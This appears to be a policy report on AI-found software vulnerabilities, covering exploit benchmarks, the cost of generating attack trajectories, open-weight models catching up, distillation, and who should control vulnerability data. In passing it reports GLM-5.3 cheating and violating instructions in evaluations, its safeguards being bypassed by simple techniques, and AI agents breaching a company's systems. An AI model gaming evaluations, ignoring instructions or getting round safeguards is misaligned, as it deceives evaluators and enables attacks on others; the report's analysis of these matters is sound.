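Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds open-source programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which cause a crash, a technique called fuzzing. By May 2025 it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). For many of these vulnerabilities, anyone can obtain the crashing input, the flawed code and the repair, and turn them into a training task.

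Researchers have already compiled thousands of such flaws into benchmarks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of exploit-writing tasks.

| Benchmark | Size | Main sources | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | OSS-Fuzz | Trigger a known flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 flaws in 139 projects | OSS-Fuzz, partly through CyberGym | Find a flaw, trigger it and patch it |
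| ExploitGym | 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | CyberGym, Chrome's bug tracker, public collections of kernel flaws | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit |

The three overlap, so the number of distinct flaws is smaller than the sum. All of them are realistic, though. The median project in CyberGym-E2E has 613,227 lines of code, and the median repair changes seven lines.

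Software and AI agents did most of the work of assembling CyberGym-E2E. Automatic checks cut the initial pool roughly in half, to about 1,400 flaws, and then to about 1,200. Agents got the projects' own tests running for about 800 of those. Experts read the test scripts and results and rejected 26%, which left 615 tasks. The same process has since brought the total to 920. The experts only had to judge whether the tests were good enough, because OSS-Fuzz had already confirmed that the flaws were real.

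Models can also fill gaps in the public record. Some of the flaws Wang and colleagues wanted had no public input that triggered them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the inputs and the researchers checked them by hand.

Generating attack logs from such tasks is cheap. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, so one attempt at all 898 cost about $31,000. It produced 120 working exploits, at about $260 each. An exploit cost about $420 with GPT-5.4 and $1,430 with GLM-5.1, an older open-weight model from Z.ai that succeeded only four times. Anthropic and OpenAI had given the researchers access with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers don't get, so a competitor would have to use its own model or one with weak safeguards.

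Publicly known flaws are a skewed substitute for program data. Fuzzing mostly finds mistakes that make a program crash, so it tends to miss flaws like the one in wolfSSL, which accepted a forged certificate and kept running normally. Public collections also contain few convincing false alarms and few expert opinions on severity. Most developers can already train on this material, so it gives a competitor no advantage over them. It is still useful for training, as OpenAegis showed.

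### Generating data with one's own model

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to the company's page for *GLM-5.3*, both models use the same base model and every improvement came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments.

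*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai had AI agents build practice environments because its developers could not build enough themselves. For some tasks, agents also produced the scoring. Z.ai trusted an automatic grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company used this method for training tasks in general and has not disclosed its training data, so we don't know what share of its cyber tasks were made this way.

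| Z.ai's tests | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 caught up with the leading American models at triggering known flaws but remained more than 20 points behind at building exploits. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a developer relying on public material, which contains far more crashing inputs than finished exploits. Even so, the model's exploit score more than doubled in two months, and Z.ai wrote that its cyber skills grew faster than the company had expected.

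There is some reason to doubt the exact scores. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular saw the model violate instructions in some evaluations and carry out multistage attacks in others.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of the paper's simulated tests. The paper describes Glasswing as a head start for defenders and says that models of similar ability have now arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from portraying its release as reckless, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.3 to be the most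 cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

#### A rival program with its own experts

Z.ai has also begun to produce records much like Glasswing's. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the flaws as verified and lists the partners in this work, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University and the security firms Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. Z.ai's count is higher than the 1,587 that Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed by May, but it is self-reported and may reflect a looser standard.

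Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans customers' code, alongside the model (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the release). The service could give Z.ai more trajectories and verdicts to use, if its terms allow it.

OpenAI can also replace any records it lacks from Anthropic with its own. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system and three critical ones in a popular database, in addition to the flaws in V8 and an operating system's core.

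Two programs can search the same code and end up with different records. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the developer of radare2, a tool for analyzing programs, had already fixed the bugs found with early access to Daybreak when Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports. The developer found no false positives among them and gave much of the credit to Anthropic's private harness, the software that runs the model and checks its findings. A rival can thus produce the same kind of data without knowing about the same flaws, so a record of an unpatched flaw is still worth stealing even if the rival has thousands of others.

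#### How quickly open models catch up

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. The institute considered the comparison on long attacks weaker because it used fewer tests.

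At the time, it was unclear whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20. K3 did better at moving through a simulated company network, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

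Moonshot then gave the same base model much more reinforcement learning and released the result in October as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights from November, so this level of skill stayed out of public hands for five months. The result doesn't show that Moonshot had caught up with Anthropic, which had a stronger model than Mythos 5 by then.

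Moonshot achieved this even though it removed hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had traced the model's hacking skill to security content in the middle stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and it removed both. On an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%.

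Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model still solved four out of five tasks. Moonshot didn't remove the data from the earliest stage of training, unlike the biology experiments, which removed a subject from the start. The test was also internal, so outsiders can't check it. Still, Moonshot removed a much broader category than the records of one defensive program. If this lowered the success rate by only 9.5 points, excluding program data alone would probably have a smaller effect on a model like this.

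### Do small or free models find the same flaws?

If cheap models can find the flaws credited to Mythos Preview, even a small company or a criminal group could produce much of the data. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, soon after Glasswing began. Fort gave other models the code around flaws from Anthropic's announcement, with some context, and asked them to look for security problems.

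All eight models in the main test detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, identified the whole problem, but most of the others missed essential parts, and one classified the code as robust.

A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quickly objected, comparing looking for a needle in a haystack with being handed the needle and a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* stressed how much context and how many hints the small models had received. Anthropic's model, by contrast, had to search the whole project and decide what to examine.

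In a follow-up test by Fort, six models examined the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

If a project has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the rest would produce about 6,660 false alarms for ten real flaws. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a repaired function closely resembles the flawed one and is harder to judge than ordinary code. A good harness can also discard many false alarms by trying to trigger each reported flaw. But a model that recognizes a flaw when shown it may still be of little use for searching.

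In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort answers that critics confuse these small experiments with AISLE's real work. Since mid-2025, AISLE's system has found over 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic. The system used several companies' models, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. Fort concludes that the advantage comes from the system around the model and the expertise built into that system.

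AISLE's record shows that a company much smaller than Anthropic could produce verified findings before Glasswing existed. It doesn't show that small models produced those findings, because the system could use large ones. Fort also accepts that the experiments don't show that open models can find a flaw and build a working attack without help.

Easy flaws take much less to find. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a flaw in a WordPress add-on with over 40,000 installations. It took six hours, and the flaw received a CVE number. This flaw was far easier to find than the one in OpenBSD, but many people could now produce modest records of this kind.

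*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a test published by "I've done some things", comes closer to the real task because models have to search old versions of real projects without hints. The programmer who wrote it chose nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found and confirmed that several models could identify each one when pointed at it. The ability to recognize a flaw is thus fairly common among models, and much of the remaining advantage lies in searching large programs, rejecting false alarms and building difficult exploits.

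### Distilling a stronger model

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, training their own models on its answers. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* gives its figures. (An exchange is a request and the model's response.)

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported focus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Basic logic and alignment techniques |
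| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | – |

The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about such attempts through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

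These numbers are large even for agent logs, where a single task can take hundreds of exchanges. Mythos Preview averaged 289 calls per task on ExploitGym. If every exchange had been one step of a task that long, DeepSeek's total would equal about 520 trajectories and Moonshot's about 11,800. CTF-Dojo's models improved noticeably after training on 486 successful trajectories, so even the smallest campaign could have produced enough data to improve a model if it had focused on hacking.

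The campaigns' reported subjects do not include hacking, though, and no one has published a measurement of how much cyber skill they transferred. Some of the benefit could be indirect, because coding and agentic reasoning are useful for attacks. Mythos Preview was open only to selected organizations, so fraudulent accounts would normally have reached weaker models. Claude's safeguards also block many requests for offensive work, so its answers would contain relatively few working exploits.

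Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains why K3 was strong at general tasks and weak at exploits. If Fable's safeguards blocked the offensive answers, K3 would have learned mostly from the rest. But K3 may also have received little security training. Whatever the cause, the weakness didn't last long. K3.1 Pro later made progress on exploits, which Moonshot attributes to its own training.

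Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Even if the researchers are right, Opus 4.8 would have passed on mainly general ability, because Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks.

Distillation gives a laboratory a reason to keep program data out of its most widely available models. If a public model has learned from the data, competitors can use ordinary requests to copy some of the skill it gained, without seeing any trajectories. Copying is harder if the laboratory restricts that skill to a specialist model for vetted users.

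However, a competitor may not need to deceive anyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT license, and OpenAegis's developers trained their model on logs from GLM-5.2. Each stronger open-weight model gives other developers a better source of training data, and its maker cannot withdraw the model after release.

### What is harder to copy

Some parts of the program data are much harder to replace than others.

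| Record | What a competitor could do instead | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in private code | Recruit its own customers, or study finished programs without their source code | No public figure |
| Failed attempts | Run its own model on many tasks | Often under $50 per run |
| Expert verdicts | Hire security firms or work with maintainers | No public price per verdict |
| Flaws under embargo | Search the same software and hope to find them | Under $20,000 for Anthropic's OpenBSD search |

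**Findings in private code** are probably the hardest to copy. Many of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found are in code that only the partner can read. A competitor could not buy similar access unless companies trusted it. It can still look for similar mistakes in public code or examine the programs that customers receive. Z.ai's reported findings include flaws in Windows and macOS, so closed source code is not a complete barrier.

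A competitor can easily produce similar failed attempts. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Failed attempts by the best closed models are harder to get, since they show which approaches did not work even for a more skilled agent. It is unknown whether those logs are better for training.

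Expert verdicts take people's time. In *GLM-5.3*, noze describes an earlier search by CyberGym's developers in which manual review of 759 crashes found only nine distinct zero-days, or about 84 crashes per confirmed flaw. The 372 radare2 reports suggest that newer systems waste much less of reviewers' time, but people still have to check the findings that a computer cannot settle.

Reviewers had assessed 6,376 findings for Anthropic by November. If each verdict took four hours at $150 an hour, that work would have cost roughly $3.8 million. A large AI company could easily afford several times that. Finding enough qualified reviewers would be harder, though Z.ai seems to have found some already, judging by its list of partners.

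A competitor can search the same software for flaws under embargo, but it can't find a particular one on demand. The scarcity of these flaws makes them dangerous to leak but adds little to their value for training, since a model can learn similar skills from an older flaw of the same kind.

### What a delay buys

Suppose that keeping program data from competitors delays an equally dangerous public model by three months. Maintainers can use that time to repair flaws. If they repair r flaws a month, the delay lasts t months and U reported flaws are still open, the share they repair is

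r × t / U.

By early September, about five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. At that rate, about 40 a month, three more months would add about 120 fixes, or 6% of the roughly 2,100 reported flaws still open.

On Anthropic's dashboard, which is the better guide to repairs, the number of flaws patched upstream rose from 421 in early September to 629 on 2 November, an increase of about 104 a month. Subtracting those 629 from the 5,087 reported findings leaves a backlog of 4,458. The result barely changes, because the number of repairs and the backlog are both larger.

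| Source of the figures | Repairs in three months | Repairs at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, early September | About 120 of 2,100 (6%) | About 1,210 (58%) |
| Dashboard, November | About 310 of 4,458 (7%) | About 3,120 (70%) |

Neither estimate measures how much safer users become. The backlog includes duplicates and minor bugs that maintainers may never fix, and they tend to repair the most serious flaws first, so the share of dangerous flaws repaired could be considerably higher than 7%. But many users may not install the patches. The figures also leave out the partners' private code, where repairs may be much faster.

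New findings also added almost 3,000 entries to the ledger, excluding duplicates, between early September and November, or nearly 1,500 a month. Even at ten times the November rate, maintainers would repair only about 1,040 a month. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had not yet reported all the new entries and it updates the ledger in batches. Still, three months of fast repair would not necessarily empty the list. Software can get safer even while its list of known flaws grows, because finding a flaw doesn't create it.

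The three-month figure is also an assumption. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months reflects differences in computing power, general training and staff as well as data from defensive programs, so withholding that data may account for only a small part of the gap. If withholding it delays competitors by two weeks, that leaves time for about 50 repairs at the November rate, or 1% of the backlog.

Ten times the speed is conceivable if enough people do the work. According to pancake, Firefox 150 included 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos, the result of about two months' work by over 100 developers. That is about 135 a month in one project, more than the 104 a month across all the open-source projects that Anthropic scans. Radare2, by contrast, received 372 reports and has one maintainer, who works on it as a hobby.

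Faster repair makes any delay more valuable, and it helps even without one. Maintainers would need 30 months to make 3,120 repairs at the November rate, but only three months at ten times that rate. All the gaps that AISI has reported between closed and open models are much shorter than 30 months.

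## Who should control the data?

A competitor can produce similar training data but cannot easily reproduce a laboratory's list of unfixed flaws, so whoever controls the program data has to guard that list until maintainers fix the software. The controller also has to decide whether a model may be trained on the records. No single party is well suited to both jobs, because the people who can fix a flaw often lack the means to guard the records, and the companies that can guard them have the most to gain from training on them.

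The table compares five candidates. No published study appears to rate them on these criteria, so the ratings are analysis.

| Who controls the data | Security of storage | Incentive to fix flaws | Incentive to train | Accountability | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Professional, but one large target | Moderate | Very strong | Mostly to paying customers | Favors the leading laboratories |
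| Software's owner or maintainer | Varies widely; each holds little | Strong, but volunteers lack time | Weak, unless it also develops AI | To users, if a deadline applies | Spreads the data out |
| Finder or reviewer | Varies | Moderate | Growing, as firms build their own tools | To clients | Helps specialist firms |
| State | Strong, but a prime target for spies | Mixed, because some agencies attack | Strong for those agencies | Limited by secrecy | Depends on whom it shares with |
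| Independent body | Untested | Strong, if that is its purpose | Weak | Depends on its charter | Good, if everyone gets the same terms |

### The AI developer

The practical argument for leaving the data with the AI developer is that it already has the data from its own scans. Giving control to anyone else requires a transfer, which creates another copy that someone could steal. A large AI lab also has a professional security team, which most open-source projects do not.

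Two incidents in 2026 weaken the argument about security. In April, news outlets reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. An intruder could use the model to look for new flaws, though access to the model is different from access to stored findings. In October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*). They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that it had not exposed conversations, model weights or source code, and that Cathedral overstated the risk.

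If Anthropic's account is right, keeping conversations separate from the business systems worked. The internal messages are still a concern, because engineers discuss their work in them and one paragraph about a flaw may be all an attacker needs. Nothing suggests that the messages Cathedral reached described unfixed flaws, but a laboratory could guard its trajectories well and still leak the most dangerous facts in them through its chat system.

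Outsiders also have few ways to check what a developer does. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that Anthropic did not release the raw data behind the results it published in May. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of it, since many of the flaws were still unfixed. But any developer could withhold its records for the same reason, so the main check would have to come from an auditor bound to secrecy rather than from publication.

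Control of the data also raises a competition problem. The May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that the publication ProMarket had asked whether giving only selected companies access to the model Mythos Preview broke US antitrust law. A similar concern applies to the records from open-source scans, because maintainers who judge reports for free could be improving one company's product while its rivals get nothing.

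### The software's owner or maintainer

Only the owner or maintainer can put a fix into the official version of the software, and security practice already gives them much of the authority over a vulnerability report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls a report "a claim, not a verdict" and says maintainers decide whether it describes a real vulnerability, ideally in dialogue with the person who sent it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed disclosure process for critical flaws also gives maintainers the final say on who gets early warning.

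Giving maintainers control would also spread the records out. If wolfSSL's maintainers held only the records about wolfSSL, a thief who broke into their systems would learn nothing about PHP or Firefox. Most maintainers also have no language model to train on the records.

However, some maintainers are poorly equipped to keep secrets, especially volunteers who suddenly receive hundreds of reports, as radare2's did. Owners may also have reasons to hide a flaw, which is why finders began setting disclosure deadlines. Glasswing partners that develop their own AI models would have the same temptation as Anthropic to train on the data.

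Maintainers who receive a report but not the trajectory can decide when to publish the flaw, but they have no practical way to stop the laboratory from training on the trajectory.

### The person or firm that found or checked the flaw

Bug bounty researchers came close to claiming this kind of control when they objected that HackerOne might use their reports to build a competing AI system. Their argument was partly about fairness, since they had done the work. A security firm that is allowed to reuse what it learns can also help projects it has never worked with. OpenAI reports that Trail of Bits engineers worked full-time on 19 open-source projects, identifying hundreds of security issues and merging dozens of patches. They also built reusable tools, including software for analyzing old CVEs.

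The same freedom gives the firm a reason to train its own models and sell them. A small firm may also be easier to break into than a laboratory, especially if it holds findings from several laboratories.

It can also be hard to say who found a flaw. If finding a flaw gave someone control over it, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz could each have claimed control in the PHP case, and any of them could have published what the others wanted to keep secret. Giving finders control works only when they all agree, and they may not know about one another.

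### The state

A government can compare reports from many industries, warn operators of power and water systems, and require companies to act. The United States has begun to do some of this through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* reports that the clearinghouse launched on 14 July 2026 and relies on leading models including Mythos.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary program for companies that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, merges duplicates and passes the results to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Merging duplicates would save maintainers work, since Anthropic's ledger alone contains many repeats.

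The program also fills a gap that *Policy Pulse* (2026) identified in June, when it criticized the executive order behind the program for not explaining how AI-found flaws would reach defenders. But in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, although the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. In September, Wiley warned that companies could lose legal protection for sharing threat information, because the 2015 law that provides it would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

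The main objection to state control is that governments also carry out cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive operations. A later presidential memorandum created a program for private companies to carry out federally controlled cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Neither is evidence that flaws sent to Gold Eagle reach offensive teams. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, one of Gold Eagle's three managers, so a company has good reason to ask for written limits before it sends anything.

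Existing rules in China, the European Union and the United States show how differently states can handle this conflict.

#### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that provides hardware or software must report a flaw in its product within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It must also repair the flaw promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Researchers may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's provider.

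Accounts differ on who must report. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) extends the duty to researchers, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators. Duan and Xie place the two-day duty on product providers and say the rules encourage others to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also describes it as a vendor duty. The difference matters less than it seems, because once a researcher tells a provider about a flaw, the provider has two days to report it.

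The ministry then shares the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and China's national emergency response center, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The center's partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, which is an intelligence service.

There is good evidence that intelligence services have used other reporting channels for attacks. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws while the ministry's hackers used them. By 2023, 151 companies supplied the database. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from its membership rules that these companies must together provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, and judged that the ministry almost certainly evaluates the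 vulnerabilities for offensive use. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked files from the Chinese security firm i-Soon mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest.

The evidence about the 2021 rule is less direct. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. Their research shows that intelligence officers can get the reports, but it does not trace any particular report to a particular attack.

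Mandatory reporting may have helped some Chinese defenders, because security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. But the reports have not reliably reached the companies that could fix the flaws. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its own products but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. Entries in China's public database of flaws in industrial control systems fell from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020 to ten in 2022.

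The rule could also apply to data from Glasswing. According to Cary and Del Rosso, it covers companies doing business in China, which would include partners such as Apple and Microsoft. If Mythos finds a flaw in a product that a partner sells there, the partner may have to describe it to the Chinese government within two days, regardless of its agreement with Anthropic. This is an inference from the rule, and no company is known to have reported a Glasswing finding this way. The partner would have to report the flaw but not the agent's trajectory, so the government would get the most urgent information but not the best training data.

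#### The EU's duty to report attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act collects much less. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if attackers are actively exploiting it, though they must also report severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists three deadlines: 24 hours after learning about the problem for an early warning, 72 hours for a full notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available for a final report.

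NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 as planned. The Act's remaining obligations apply from December 2027. According to TechTarget, the reporting duty also applies to organizations that support open-source software, but not to flaws patched before attackers exploit them.

Most of Anthropic's backlog would probably fall outside this rule, because a model's discovery of a flaw is not an attack. The authorities receive a smaller set of flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. A leak from their files could still spread that knowledge, but it would usually do less additional harm than a leak of flaws that no attacker has found.

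Collecting so little also limits what the authorities can do before an attack. In *Get Ready* (2026), Skadden expects the duty to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws and to tell customers and other governments about them. That should help with repair, but the details could leak from each additional government that receives them, and some of those governments have offensive programs.

#### The US process for keeping flaws secret

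The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides what happens to flaws the government has learned about. Its public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Short of disclosing a flaw, agencies can also limit their own use of it, warn allied governments secretly, or tell certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

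A board of agencies decides whether to disclose a flaw. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists the CIA, the NSA and the Commerce Department among the board's members. If the board votes to disclose, the software company should hear within seven business days when possible. The NSA provides the board's secretariat and must publish an annual report.

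Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in a statement reproduced in *Document* (Sauter, 2017). He called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep theirs. He also argued that the flaws the government disclosed would probably not be the ones its adversaries were using, since it can't see what they have found.

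AI weakens that second argument. If several countries run similar models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so an adversary is more likely to know about any flaw the NSA keeps. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the process.

The process also has a weak legal basis. An expert quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out that it is "policy not law", so any administration can change it. Its charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which, as worded, could include one that a company sends to Gold Eagle. A company that shares a flaw to get it fixed would want a guarantee that no board can vote to keep it secret.

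None of these reporting duties addresses whether an agency may train a model on what it receives. An intelligence service with its own models would have an obvious reason to do so, and secrecy would make it very hard for outsiders to find out.

### One large store or many small ones

Cary and Del Rosso advised the United States against copying China's database, partly because such a database would be a major target for foreign intelligence services. They also saw little defensive benefit, because companies typically took only nine days to patch a reported flaw, leaving little time to use the information.

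That second reason is now weaker for flaws found with AI, given Anthropic's backlog of 4,458 unpatched findings. A central store would give defenders more time to act on warnings than it would have in 2023, but it would also give anyone who stole the data more time to use it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that those 4,458 flaws are either in one store or divided equally among 100 separate ones. A thief has a 1% chance of breaking into the large store in a given year and a 3% chance of breaking into each small one. (These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent.)

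| | One store | 100 stores |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flaws stolen per year | 45 | 134 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 1% | 95% |
| Flaws lost in each theft | 4,458 | About 45 |

The single store loses fewer flaws on average because it is better guarded, but its worst case is far more damaging. At the November rate of about 104 repairs a month, maintainers could fix 45 stolen flaws in about two weeks, but fixing 4,458 would take them more than three and a half years. An attacker with the whole list could also pick the most useful flaws and combine them.

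Dividing the records helps less if all the stores depend on the same software, because one weakness could give an attacker access to many of them. The Cathedral intrusion began in third-party software, and organizations share suppliers.

A central service would be safer if it held less information. A clearinghouse that merges duplicate reports does not need trajectories or working exploits. File fingerprints alone are not enough, because two people who find the same flaw will write different proofs of concept. The clearinghouse needs at least the software's name, the flaw's location and a short description, which are already sensitive. It should therefore delete the private details of each flaw once a fix is in wide use, and leave the fuller records with whoever is repairing the software.

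### An independent body

A nonprofit that doesn't sell AI models or conduct offensive cyber operations would have fewer reasons to misuse the data. It could offer every developer the same terms and refuse to let any of them train on a record. The closest existing example is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Leiserson and colleagues proposed an international board for the public catalogue of flaws, but no published proposal appears to give such a body control over training on program data.

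Such a body might model its rules on a proposal from biology. In 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* a graded system called Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could help an AI model design dangerous viruses. Most biological data would stay open, with stricter controls for the small share that connects a virus's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads.

An independent body could set similar levels of access to program data. Anyone could see published patches, and registered researchers could also see verdicts on fixed flaws. Exploits and trajectories would stay on secure computers, where approved researchers could use them but not copy them. This would let academics run the missing experiments on how much program data improves attacks, without giving them the whole collection.

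The analogy with biology fails in several ways that affect the design:

- A flaw becomes much less dangerous once people install the patch, whereas a virus's genetic sequence stays dangerous. Grades for program data should therefore fall over time. A trajectory's grade should fall more slowly than a report's, because the skills it teaches outlast the patch.
- The most dangerous software records are often the ones that someone needs immediately. A maintainer who has to fix a critical flaw today can't wait weeks for a committee to approve access.
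- Measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory and often months of work. Someone with a good model can search public code for the same flaw directly, so restricting a record gives less lasting protection.
- A university can vouch for a biologist, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers who work under their own names or pseudonyms, with no institution behind them.

An independent body would also have to be built from almost nothing. It would need secure computers, staff who understand exploits, and its own funding. That funding could not come mainly from the laboratories the body is supposed to restrain, or from a single source, as the CVE program's does. If the body collected every developer's unfixed flaws, it would become the large target that Cary and Del Rosso warned about.

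### Splitting the decisions

The candidates' strengths differ so much that it makes sense to divide control among them. Different candidates could store a record, decide when to disclose the flaw, and decide whether a model may train on the record.

OpenAI's proposed process for critical vulnerabilities already shares access to a flaw among several groups. Zorz describes five stages. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around the patch. Organizations such as software distributors and hosting companies then get a head start on protecting their users. Governments join in the third stage, and a wider group of companies joins in the fourth. After the patch comes out, the participants publish guidance and help people install it.

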